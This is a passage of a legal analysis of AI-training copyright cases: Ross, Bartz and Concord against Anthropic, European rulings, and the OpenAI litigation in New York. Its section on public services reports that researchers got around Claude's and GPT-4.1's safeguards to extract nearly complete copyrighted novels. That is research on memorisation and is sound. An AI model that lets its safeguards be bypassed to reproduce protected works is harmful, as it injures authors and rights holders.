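Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the second view for the Copyright Alliance, and there is a good argument for it. Headnotes are short and partly taken from judges' opinions, and Bibas thought their limited creativity favoured Ross. Novels get much stronger protection, so an author has an advantage that Thomson Reuters lacked. The court also rejected Ross's defence even though its customers never saw a headnote, so a developer cannot assume that training is fair just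 because users never see the copied text.

Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use, says the decision does fair use "a disservice". Its concern makes most sense for small companies and researchers who want to build better tools for finding public-domain information. Ross was trying to make court opinions easier to search, and the dominant company in the field was able to stop it. But Ross would have been free to use questions written from the opinions themselves. The ruling makes entering the market more expensive, but anyone can still use the opinions.

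The narrower reading fits the opinion better. The judges had evidence of one product built to replace another, and they did not have to decide how fair use applies when a model has thousands of uses and competes with its training material in only a few. Their reasoning is still likely to matter in those cases. Lawyers told Law360 that they expected other litigants to test how far it extends almost immediately.

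### Rehearing and the Supreme Court

Ross announced in early October that it would seek Supreme Court review, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). It first asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the appeal, after the court's clerk gave it until 3 November to file. Ross argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. It had also pointed the panel to a Justice Department statement on AI and copyright, which Thomson Reuters said did not support Ross's defence.

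The court refused on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, said the ruling exposed AI developers to severe liability and confirmed that Ross would go to the Supreme Court. Ross normally has 90 days from the refusal to file, which gives it until early March 2027.

The Supreme Court accepts only a small fraction of the cases it receives, and often waits until appeals courts disagree. No other appeals court has yet ruled on fair use in AI training. The justices might also prefer a case about a generative model, or one that has reached a final judgment, which this one hasn't because the trial court still has to deal with the remaining headnotes. If they take the appeal, their decision would bind every court considering whether to follow Alsup.

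## Lawsuits over what AI models repeat to users

Ross never showed its customers the headnotes, and the authors who sued Anthropic never alleged that Claude had shown users passages from their books. Alsup wrote that they would have had "a different case" if Claude's output had been infringing. Music publishers are now suing Anthropic, alleging that Claude's output infringes their copyrights in song lyrics.

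### What the missing output did for Anthropic

Alsup's conclusions on the first, third and fourth factors all drew on the missing output, but some needed it more than others.

Under the first fair use factor, Alsup answered the claim that Anthropic had trained its models to memorise creative expression by saying that the models had not reproduced that expression to the public. Without this fact, he could still have said that the purpose of training was to write new text. But he would have lost his comparison with Google's limits on snippets, and he would have had to explain why a model that also reproduces the book for users has such a different purpose from the book.

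Under the third factor, Alsup accepted the copying of whole books for two reasons. Training requires a large volume of text, and the benefits of training on good writing "were not offset by revelations to the public" of the books themselves. If Claude gave people whole chapters, only the first reason would still apply, and Leval's test, which depends on how much the public can read, would count against Anthropic.

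Of the four fair use factors, the fourth, the effect on the market for the work, depends most on whether a model repeats books to users. A reader who can get a book from a chatbot has less reason to buy it, which is ordinary market substitution. Alsup's reasoning about competing works and training licences would not help Anthropic against that argument.

Alsup's order does not explain what would follow in the "different case" where the model's output infringed. The authors might be able to sue over the output while the training remained fair use, which would fit Alsup's practice of judging each use separately. Or the output might also count against fair use for the training. The second reading has good support, because Alsup mentioned the different case while weighing the market effect of the training copies. Much of the dispute over lyrics is about which reading is right.

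### One book, three kinds of output

Suppose Anthropic trains Claude on Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, a user asks for a summary of the museum theft in the book, and Claude gives the main facts in its own words. Copyright does not protect facts, and Alsup said that competition from other summaries of the same events is not a harm the Copyright Act prevents. A long retelling that follows Johnson's book chapter by chapter, which Alsup did not discuss, would be riskier for Anthropic because copyright can protect an author's arrangement of facts.

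If another user asks Claude for a new true-crime story in a style similar to Johnson's, and Claude borrows no text or other protected material, the story would be lawful competition under Alsup's reasoning. However, he was considering style that a model had distilled from thousands of works. He noted that Claude had not reproduced even one author's identifiable style, so he did not have to decide whether a close imitation of Johnson would be lawful.

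If a third user receives a chapter of Johnson's book word for word, Alsup's ruling does not cover that output. Johnson could sue over the output itself and, on the broader reading of the order, also use it as evidence that the training was not fair use.

### Concord Music v. Anthropic

Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, ten months before Bartz did. Their case is before Judge Eumi Lee, in the same federal district as Alsup's and Chhabria's cases. It now covers the lyrics to 499 songs.

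TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that Anthropic agreed early on to keep its safeguards against lyric output, which left the publishers' request for an order against training on lyrics still to be decided. Judge Lee refused that order in March 2025. She found the request too broad and saw no proof of irreparable harm, according to Claims Journal (2025). She did not decide whether training was fair use.

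In the same month, she dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users, because the publishers had not identified any infringement by third parties, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). She let the publishers amend the claims, and in October she allowed them to proceed, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reports. But the publishers dropped them in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its motion for summary judgment, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Their main remaining claim is that Anthropic itself infringed by training on the lyrics and reproducing them.

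Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three kinds of output. When the publishers' investigators asked for lyrics directly, Claude gave exact or nearly exact copies for all 499 songs. It also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests, including some for mash-ups. Finally, it wrote "new" lyrics, which the publishers say compete with the songs it was trained on.

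Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude makes the copy, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples. The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training material and controls the output, as its safeguards show. They also cite cases in which courts held companies liable for giving copies to a copyright owner's investigator. The investigators' results are good evidence of what Claude could do at the time, but they are a poor guide to how often customers received lyrics.

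#### Whether training and output are one use

The publishers say that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could answer requests for them. In their view, Claude's ability to write code or help with drug research does not justify copying songs. Alsup considered the purpose of training a general model. The publishers say that he and Chhabria should have considered how Anthropic and Meta used the particular works.

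Anthropic replies that the publishers are merging two uses that *Warhol* requires a judge to separate, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). In Alsup's court, however, the company argued that collecting books and training on them were a single use. Alsup's method supports the new position, because if a judge can separate collecting a pirated library from training on it, she can also separate training from Claude's later verbatim output of a lyric.

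Anthropic adds that it can't have trained Claude in order to reproduce lyrics, because people can already read them free online and Claude has safeguards against repeating them. The first point is weak, since many lyric sites pay for a licence. The second depends on when Anthropic added the safeguards. The publishers say it did so only after they sued, while Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them.

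The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic needed to copy the lyrics. Anthropic says it had no particular need for them and collected them along with other text from the web. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers consider this an admission that Anthropic had no justification for copying them. Anthropic answers that a general model needed essentially all public web text, of which lyrics were a tiny part. Alsup accepted a similar argument about the number of books needed for training, which helps Anthropic here, but he also relied on the fact that the public received none of the text.

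#### The market for lyrics

The publishers' best argument about market harm is that a chatbot that displays their lyrics without paying replaces a licensed source. They already license lyrics to websites, streaming services and suppliers such as LyricFind, which passes them on to Google. These licences cover showing lyrics to readers, not training models on them, so the argument does not depend on a market for training licences and avoids the circularity that troubled Alsup's critics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that models should not output copyrighted content because doing so is illegal.

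According to PayAuthors' summary, Anthropic's expert evidence is that Claude has not reduced people's interest in looking up lyrics online and that its current safeguards are "extremely effective". The publishers answer that they need only show likely harm if the practice became widespread. That is the correct question for the fourth fair use factor, but they still have to define the practice, because widespread verbatim output would probably damage lyric licensing, while widespread training with effective safeguards might not affect it.

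The publishers also argue market dilution, which is easier to trace in music than in books. Streaming services such as Spotify divide a pool of money according to each song's share of plays. If AI songs increase total plays, a human songwriter's share falls even when people play her songs as often as before. But Claude writes lyrics and doesn't make recordings, so the publishers have to link its lyrics to the AI songs on those services. Anthropic can also cite Universal, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

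#### The hearings in October 2026

Judge Lee heard the motions on 21 October. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Judge Lee asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported their claim that demand for their own songs was threatened. The number of requests shows that people want Claude to write lyrics, but not that they would otherwise have paid a songwriter.

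Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that the judge appeared open to finding the training fair and said that mash-ups might be too. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing on 30 October she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output. The categories matter because she could approve the training and still find that the verbatim lyrics infringed.

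By early December 2026 she had not announced a decision on fair use. On 4 November, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims in the publishers' second suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs and also names Amodei. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* says the publishers may amend that complaint. In September, Fortune (2026) counted five music copyright suits against Anthropic. The company cites Alsup's ruling in its defence.

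### How much of a book a model retains

Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books. Researchers have measured memorisation in other models and found that the amount varies greatly from book to book.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 200 books from Books3 to test 14 models that anyone can download. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens from each book, starting a new one every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

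They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or about one attempt in a thousand. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Text that a model has not memorised will rarely reach 0.1 per cent.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel from its first few words.

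These results are consistent with Chhabria's finding that neither side's experts could get more than 50 words from any of the thirteen authors' books, since a model can retain one book and very little of another. But they show that his finding cannot be applied to every book Meta used.

A single passage in this test is also short, at 50 tokens, or about 38 words by Anthropic's estimate of 1.3 tokens per word. That is shorter than the excerpts Chhabria considered too short to replace a book. The finding becomes important in court when a model reproduces passage after passage. Cooper and colleagues say that a court may also want a higher threshold than scientists do, because text that appears once in thousands of attempts poses little practical risk. Their later work found that researchers can often get a nearly exact version of such a passage on the first attempt, which complicates this argument.

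Given this research, developers can no longer say that their models contain only general statistics about language, and the author of a heavily memorised book may have a strong claim. But authors will find it harder to sue as a class over memorisation if each book has to be tested separately.

### Public services with safeguards

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four public services in August and September 2025. They measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they could recover in long, nearly exact stretches:

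| Model | Share of the book recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. They warn against using the figures to rank the services, because they used different settings for each. They also tried ten other books still in copyright, mostly chosen because Llama had memorised them heavily. Most of their attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book, although Claude produced two of the copyrighted books almost in full.

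Alsup had written that Anthropic's software was there "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users". That now looks too strong as a general description of Claude, because a model on sale before his ruling could produce almost an entire copyrighted novel a few months later, at least for people determined to defeat the safeguards.

The experiment does less to undermine Alsup's decision about Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, because they did not allege any infringing output and a judge decides a motion on the claims and evidence the parties put forward. Alsup also assumed that the models could recite the books. Proof that Claude had memorised *Harry Potter* is consistent with that assumption, but it casts doubt on his account of the filters.

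Other copyright owners can therefore use the research to argue that their evidence is different, but Anthropic will probably reply that few people would go to so much trouble to read a novel. The Google Books case partly supports that reply. After a great deal of work, the plaintiffs there could recover at most 16 per cent of a book from Google's search tool, in disconnected fragments, and Leval still found fair use. But an almost complete novel is a much better substitute for the book than scattered fragments, and someone who gets one out of Claude can pass it on. The publishers suing over lyrics have an easier case, because they say Claude gave them full lyrics when they simply asked.

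### Two European rulings on whether a model is a copy

Two European courts considered in November 2025 whether a trained model can itself be an infringing copy, and reached different answers.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics to nine songs in response to simple requests. On 11 November the court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, even though they were stored as numerical weights, and that the output also infringed. It held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who had asked for it. German law lets developers copy works to analyse text and data, but the court decided that this exception does not cover a model that retains the works. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

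A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled mostly for Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, the photo agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, even though Stability had copied photographs to train the model. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal that part of the ruling.

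The difference is partly due to the evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced particular lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion held no copies of the photographs. The research on books suggests that both findings can be true, sometimes of the same model, depending on which work a court examines.

Neither decision binds an American judge, and Alsup did not need to choose between them because he held that any copies inside Claude's models were fair use. German law has no general fair use defence, so OpenAI could not make that argument in Munich. Even in the United States, a judge might treat the copy inside a model differently if the developer releases the weights. Cooper and colleagues point out that the developer is then sharing that copy with the public. They also note that American courts can order infringing copies destroyed, which might include the model.

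## The OpenAI cases in New York: arguments for and against following the ruling

Book authors and news organisations are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Their cases are before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Both sides want Stein to follow some of Alsup's conclusions and reject others. He doesn't have to follow any of them, because the Second Circuit's decisions bind his court and Alsup's don't. By early December 2026 he had not ruled on fair use.

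### The combined lawsuits

In 2025 a federal panel sent Stein twelve lawsuits alleging that OpenAI and Microsoft had trained language models on copyrighted works without consent or payment (Stein, *Case Management Order No. 1*, 2025). More copyright owners have sued since, including USA Today.

The book authors include John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, and the Authors Guild is also a plaintiff. Their motion covers 194 books, and they hope to represent a class. The New York Times, which sued in 2023, leads the news plaintiffs. Five news organisations have asked for summary judgment, and the publishers say OpenAI took 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

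The authors ask Stein to rule separately on OpenAI's downloads from pirate sites, its training, and the distribution of copies, much as Alsup did with Anthropic's copying. OpenAI tried to have the download claims struck. Stein refused in October 2025 because the authors had changed their legal theory but not the underlying facts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025). The authors' case covers seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

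The parties filed their main motions on 4 September 2026. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the March schedule made replies due on 6 November and set no hearing date. Stein later allowed two more weeks. About 50 outside groups and individuals asked to file their own briefs. Stein also gave the news organisations until 25 November to seek summary judgment on ChatGPT's output and on "grounding", in which a model looks up material such as current web pages to answer a question. Briefing on those claims would end on 18 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

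### What OpenAI wants Stein to follow

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the authors' cases, relies on nearly all of Alsup's reasoning about training. It quotes him on how transformative the technology is, why a developer may copy whole books when it needs so much text, and why authors have no right to training fees. It also quotes his comparison with schoolchildren and replies to Chhabria that a harm that does not count under copyright law does not start to count because there might be more of it.

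Alsup assumed that Anthropic wanted books for their expression. OpenAI goes further than he did, saying it copied books to learn general patterns of language. It points out that it measures progress during training by testing a model on text the model has never seen, which it compares to giving a student a real exam after practice papers. A model that had only memorised its training text would do badly. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI wanted its models to generalise, but a model can generalise and still write better because of the prose it learned from. The authors quote an OpenAI employee who said that a model's performance is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".

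OpenAI argues that Alsup's ruling on pirated books doesn't apply to it because the facts differ. It says that Alsup had documents describing a "general purpose library" at Anthropic, whereas nobody has evidence that OpenAI built one. In a footnote, it adds that his dictum about pirate sites was wrong. It also argues that *Google Books* requires Stein to treat the downloads and the training as a single use. The plaintiffs in that case had complained that Google permanently stored multiple copies of their books, and the court still judged the scanning by its purpose.

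Anthropic made the same argument to Alsup and lost. OpenAI has a better chance with it because *Google Books* is a Second Circuit decision, which binds Stein but not Alsup. If Stein thinks Alsup distinguished that case too easily, he has to follow the Second Circuit instead.

### What the authors want Stein to follow

The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed for the authors as a group, relies against OpenAI on Alsup's remark that taking available books from a pirate site is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", and says he "confronted this exact question". But that remark was dictum. His holding about a permanent library gives the authors firmer support, if they can show that OpenAI had one.

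The authors suing OpenAI say their evidence of its purpose in training differs from the evidence in *Bartz*. Alsup wrote that Anthropic had not trained its models to supplant the plaintiffs' books. OpenAI hired Tarun Gogineni in 2022 to improve its models' writing. In a 2025 tweet, he described his "research mission" as getting OpenAI's models to finish *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Martin's unfinished fantasy series. The authors also say he considered the displacement of writers "acceptable economic disruption".

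A jury might find this damning, but Alsup looked mainly at what a company did with its copies, and a tweet from 2025 is weak evidence of why OpenAI copied books for GPT-3 years earlier. The authors also have a statement from May 2020, just before GPT-3 came out, in which Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, commented on the threat to human writing. Even so, planning to make a general model good at fiction differs from planning to sell a substitute for Martin's novels.

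Their argument about need is stronger. They say OpenAI and Microsoft admit that they could have built a working general-purpose model without these books. Alsup accepted much the same point about Anthropic but decided that the volume of text needed was justification enough. The authors reply that needing a lot of text does not explain why it had to include their books, or any copyrighted books. They cite *Byrne v. BBC* (2001), a case about a song in a television news report, in which Stein himself wrote that "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" would count against the broadcaster.

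OpenAI answers with *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), a Second Circuit opinion by Leval that both sides cite. Leval wrote that every fair use claim needs a justification, which helps the authors. But one justification he recognised was providing a valuable service without giving the public access to the copy, and OpenAI says that describes ChatGPT.

In an October brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance argued that training is not transformative, that a transformative purpose would not settle the matter anyway, and that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the older cases OpenAI cites. It also called the defendants' reliance on Alsup and Chhabria misplaced, because fair use depends on the facts of each case. The *Warhol* criticism is fairest where Alsup found training transformative without weighing Anthropic's revenue. It does not affect his decision to judge each use separately,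 an approach he also took from *Warhol* and that the authors want Stein to follow.

The Alliance also says that knowingly using pirated books should weigh heavily against fair use. Alsup refused to rely on bad faith, but Stein may have to consider it. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), the case about a leaked training manual that Alsup also discussed, the Second Circuit held it against a copier that he knew his access was unauthorised. But the court did not give this much weight, and still thought the use was probably fair. The Supreme Court has since doubted that bad faith matters at all.

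### How the evidence differs from Anthropic's

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Books | Books and news articles |
| Source of pirated books | Books3, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror | LibGen and, the authors say, another pirate source |
| What happened to them | Anthropic kept them in its central library | OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in 2022 |
| Copied output | The authors alleged none | Plaintiffs allege copied passages, and infringing summaries and outlines |
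| Licences | Talks with publishers lapsed | OpenAI has signed deals, including with the Associated Press and Axel Springer |

Under Alsup's reasoning, the most important difference is what happened to the pirated files. OpenAI first downloaded books from LibGen in 2018. Two employees later downloaded more, including Benjamin Mann, who went on to co-found Anthropic and download pirated books for it too. OpenAI says it downloaded the books only to train the models that became GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If that is true, only Alsup's dictum would cover the downloads, not his holding about a library.

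The authors dispute this, saying that OpenAI put the books to several other uses and that OpenAI and Microsoft passed copies to each other and to third parties. On Alsup's approach, each of those uses would need its own defence. The authors also say that OpenAI deleted the files because of legal concerns, and that these were the only training collections it deleted. That suggests the company knew it had a problem, but it doesn't suggest that the company had been keeping a library.

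The authors have also gathered evidence that AI companies help pirate sites, a harm that Chhabria thought could matter but found nobody had proved. Their expert quotes operators of such sites as saying that these libraries "were dying" until nearly every major developer of language models contacted them. The operators have an interest in sounding important, and the statement does not show how much OpenAI's own downloads helped them.

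#### Copied output

Three of Alsup's findings on training relied partly on the absence of copied output, so OpenAI has tried to show that ChatGPT rarely repeats the authors' books. Its expert searched 95 million outputs from 20 million conversations and found 14 passages that matched the books exactly or nearly exactly. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors' search of 108 million conversations found 31.

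Their expert then tried to extract text deliberately, usually by giving a model a passage and asking it to continue. He used more than 5.3 million prompts, and 0.53 per cent of them worked. The longest result was 1,899 words of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 per cent of the novel. OpenAI compares this with the Google Books case, where the plaintiffs recovered up to 16 per cent of a book and still lost. On this evidence, OpenAI's position on verbatim copying of these books is close to Anthropic's, although Anthropic did not have to account for any copied passages.

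The authors have a better argument about summaries and outlines. They say that ChatGPT's accurate summaries of their books and its outlines of possible sequels infringe their copyright, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). Alsup thought competing summaries of factual events were lawful, and Stein has held that some summaries of news articles were not similar enough to infringe. But novelists invent their events, and in *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), about a quiz book on the comedy *Seinfeld*, the Second Circuit treated invented facts from the programme as protected expression.

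OpenAI replies that nobody who wants to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would settle for a short summary. This is a good argument about lost sales, but it does not show that a detailed summary is lawful. OpenAI also says that Judge Stein can approve the training now and consider particular outputs later. Anthropic makes the same argument against the music publishers.

#### News articles

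PPC Land reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions of news articles in its 20 million conversations. That is again very few, but the publishers' case did not begin with chat logs. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Stein allowed key claims to proceed partly because the publishers had given "numerous examples" of allegedly infringing output.

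Articles are usually more factual than novels, which makes the second factor slightly better for OpenAI. A bigger difference is grounding, where a model looks up articles to answer a question. A model that reports the contents of this morning's article is using it for much the same purpose as a reader, and the answer may replace a visit to the newspaper's site. Alsup's decision about training does not cover that use.

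### How Second Circuit law could change the result

Stein must follow the Second Circuit's reading of copyright law, even in lawsuits transferred to him from other parts of the country. Several of that court's decisions help OpenAI. *Google Books* treated scanning and search as one use, and also held that sales lost because a search tool gave readers unprotected facts did not count as harm. OpenAI says the same must be true of sales lost to new books that copy no one's expression. The authors answer that Google's tool told people about books, whereas a language model can help someone write a competing one.

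The authors have better precedents on licence fees in New York than Bartz and her co-plaintiffs had in California. The court in *Texaco* took such fees into account, and the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold the photocopying permissions in that case, now also offers AI licences. The authors count more than 120 publicly disclosed deals between content owners and AI companies. They put industry-wide spending on books at well above $1 billion, but that figure includes compensation for past training. If it includes the Anthropic settlement, it is much weaker evidence of the price of a voluntary licence.

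Matthew Sag, a law professor who broadly supports OpenAI's position, thinks a licensing market is developing only for large, valuable collections such as Reddit, and won't develop for the trillions of tokens that the most advanced models need. OpenAI likewise argues that dealing with individual authors would cost far more than any one book is worth. But large publishers and licensing bodies reduce that cost, and OpenAI has already bought licences from some news companies.

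These deals would not matter under Alsup's approach, which gives authors no right to the market for training licences. *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) makes that approach harder to follow in New York. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let paying clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit accepted that this was somewhat transformative but rejected the fair use defence, partly because TVEyes had deprived Fox of licence fees. So in that court, lost licence fees can count against fair use even when the purpose is transformative.

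OpenAI relies on *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), about concert posters reproduced in a book on the Grateful Dead. The Second Circuit held that a copyright owner cannot claim lost fees from a transformative market. That decision is consistent with *TVEyes* if only fees for delivering the work itself count, since TVEyes gave its clients Fox's programmes to watch. On that reading, OpenAI has the better argument about training fees, provided that Stein finds the training highly transformative. If he finds it only modestly transformative, *Texaco* and *TVEyes* would give him good grounds for counting those fees.

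*Hachette* could matter most for market dilution. Chhabria ruled against the authors in the Meta case because they had no real evidence of it. In *Hachette*, the Second Circuit put the burden on the copier to disprove market harm and let judges rely on logical inferences instead of sales data. The authors suing OpenAI say Stein can infer that a machine able to produce endless books will hurt people who write them. OpenAI replies that they must first identify a market the law protects. Chhabria has called *Hachette* a much simpler case.

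OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of a control group of books that OpenAI had not trained on, and found no statistically significant difference. This is useful evidence that ChatGPT does not replace particular books. It is weaker evidence against dilution, because large numbers of AI-written thrillers would take sales from every thriller, including those in the control group. Leonard also found no general fall in sales of the authors' books after OpenAI's products launched, which partly answers this objection. But most of these authors are famous, and Chhabria thought famous authors were the least exposed to dilution.

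The authors cite research showing that books with a lot of AI text now reach the top of Amazon's Kindle charts and depress sales of other books. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Stein has since excluded a paper on dilution co-written by Tuhin Chakrabarty, and an expert report based on it, after the plaintiffs chose not to oppose OpenAI's request to exclude them. The plaintiffs may therefore depend more on inference than they planned.

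### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case it is not a party to. The department advised Stein to treat training on copyrighted text, considered apart from a model's output, as a highly transformative fair use. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, this appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases.

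The government also rejected market dilution, which the US Copyright Office had endorsed in May 2025. It therefore agrees with Alsup on two of his most disputed conclusions. Sag agrees with most of the statement and says much of it follows a principle he has long defended, that copying a work without communicating its expression to the public should generally be lawful.

OpenAI has used the government's statement heavily. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the company was quoting 20 supporting briefs against the newspaper, including the government's. The news organisations asked Stein to give the government's view "little weight". He can do so because the statement does not bind him. The statement also addresses training separately from output, so it gives OpenAI little help with claims about summaries, copied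 articles or grounding.

Ross also cited the statement to the Third Circuit, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, but lost four weeks after the government filed it. The loss is a poor test of the statement's influence because Ross's tool was not generative.

### Other rulings

By early December 2026, no other US court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. A July 2026 summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras lists only three fair use decisions on AI training, in the cases against Ross, Anthropic and Meta, and the Ross appeal is the only addition since. In November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) also described the law as unsettled.

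Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco may also rule on fair use, in a suit by book authors against the software company Databricks and its subsidiary Mosaic. He is due to hear fair use motions on 18 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Databricks had argued that the authors accused it only of copying their books early in the development of its DBRX model, not of training the model on them, but Breyer refused to dismiss the claim. Alsup left a similar question undecided for the copies that Anthropic's engineers made for purposes other than training.
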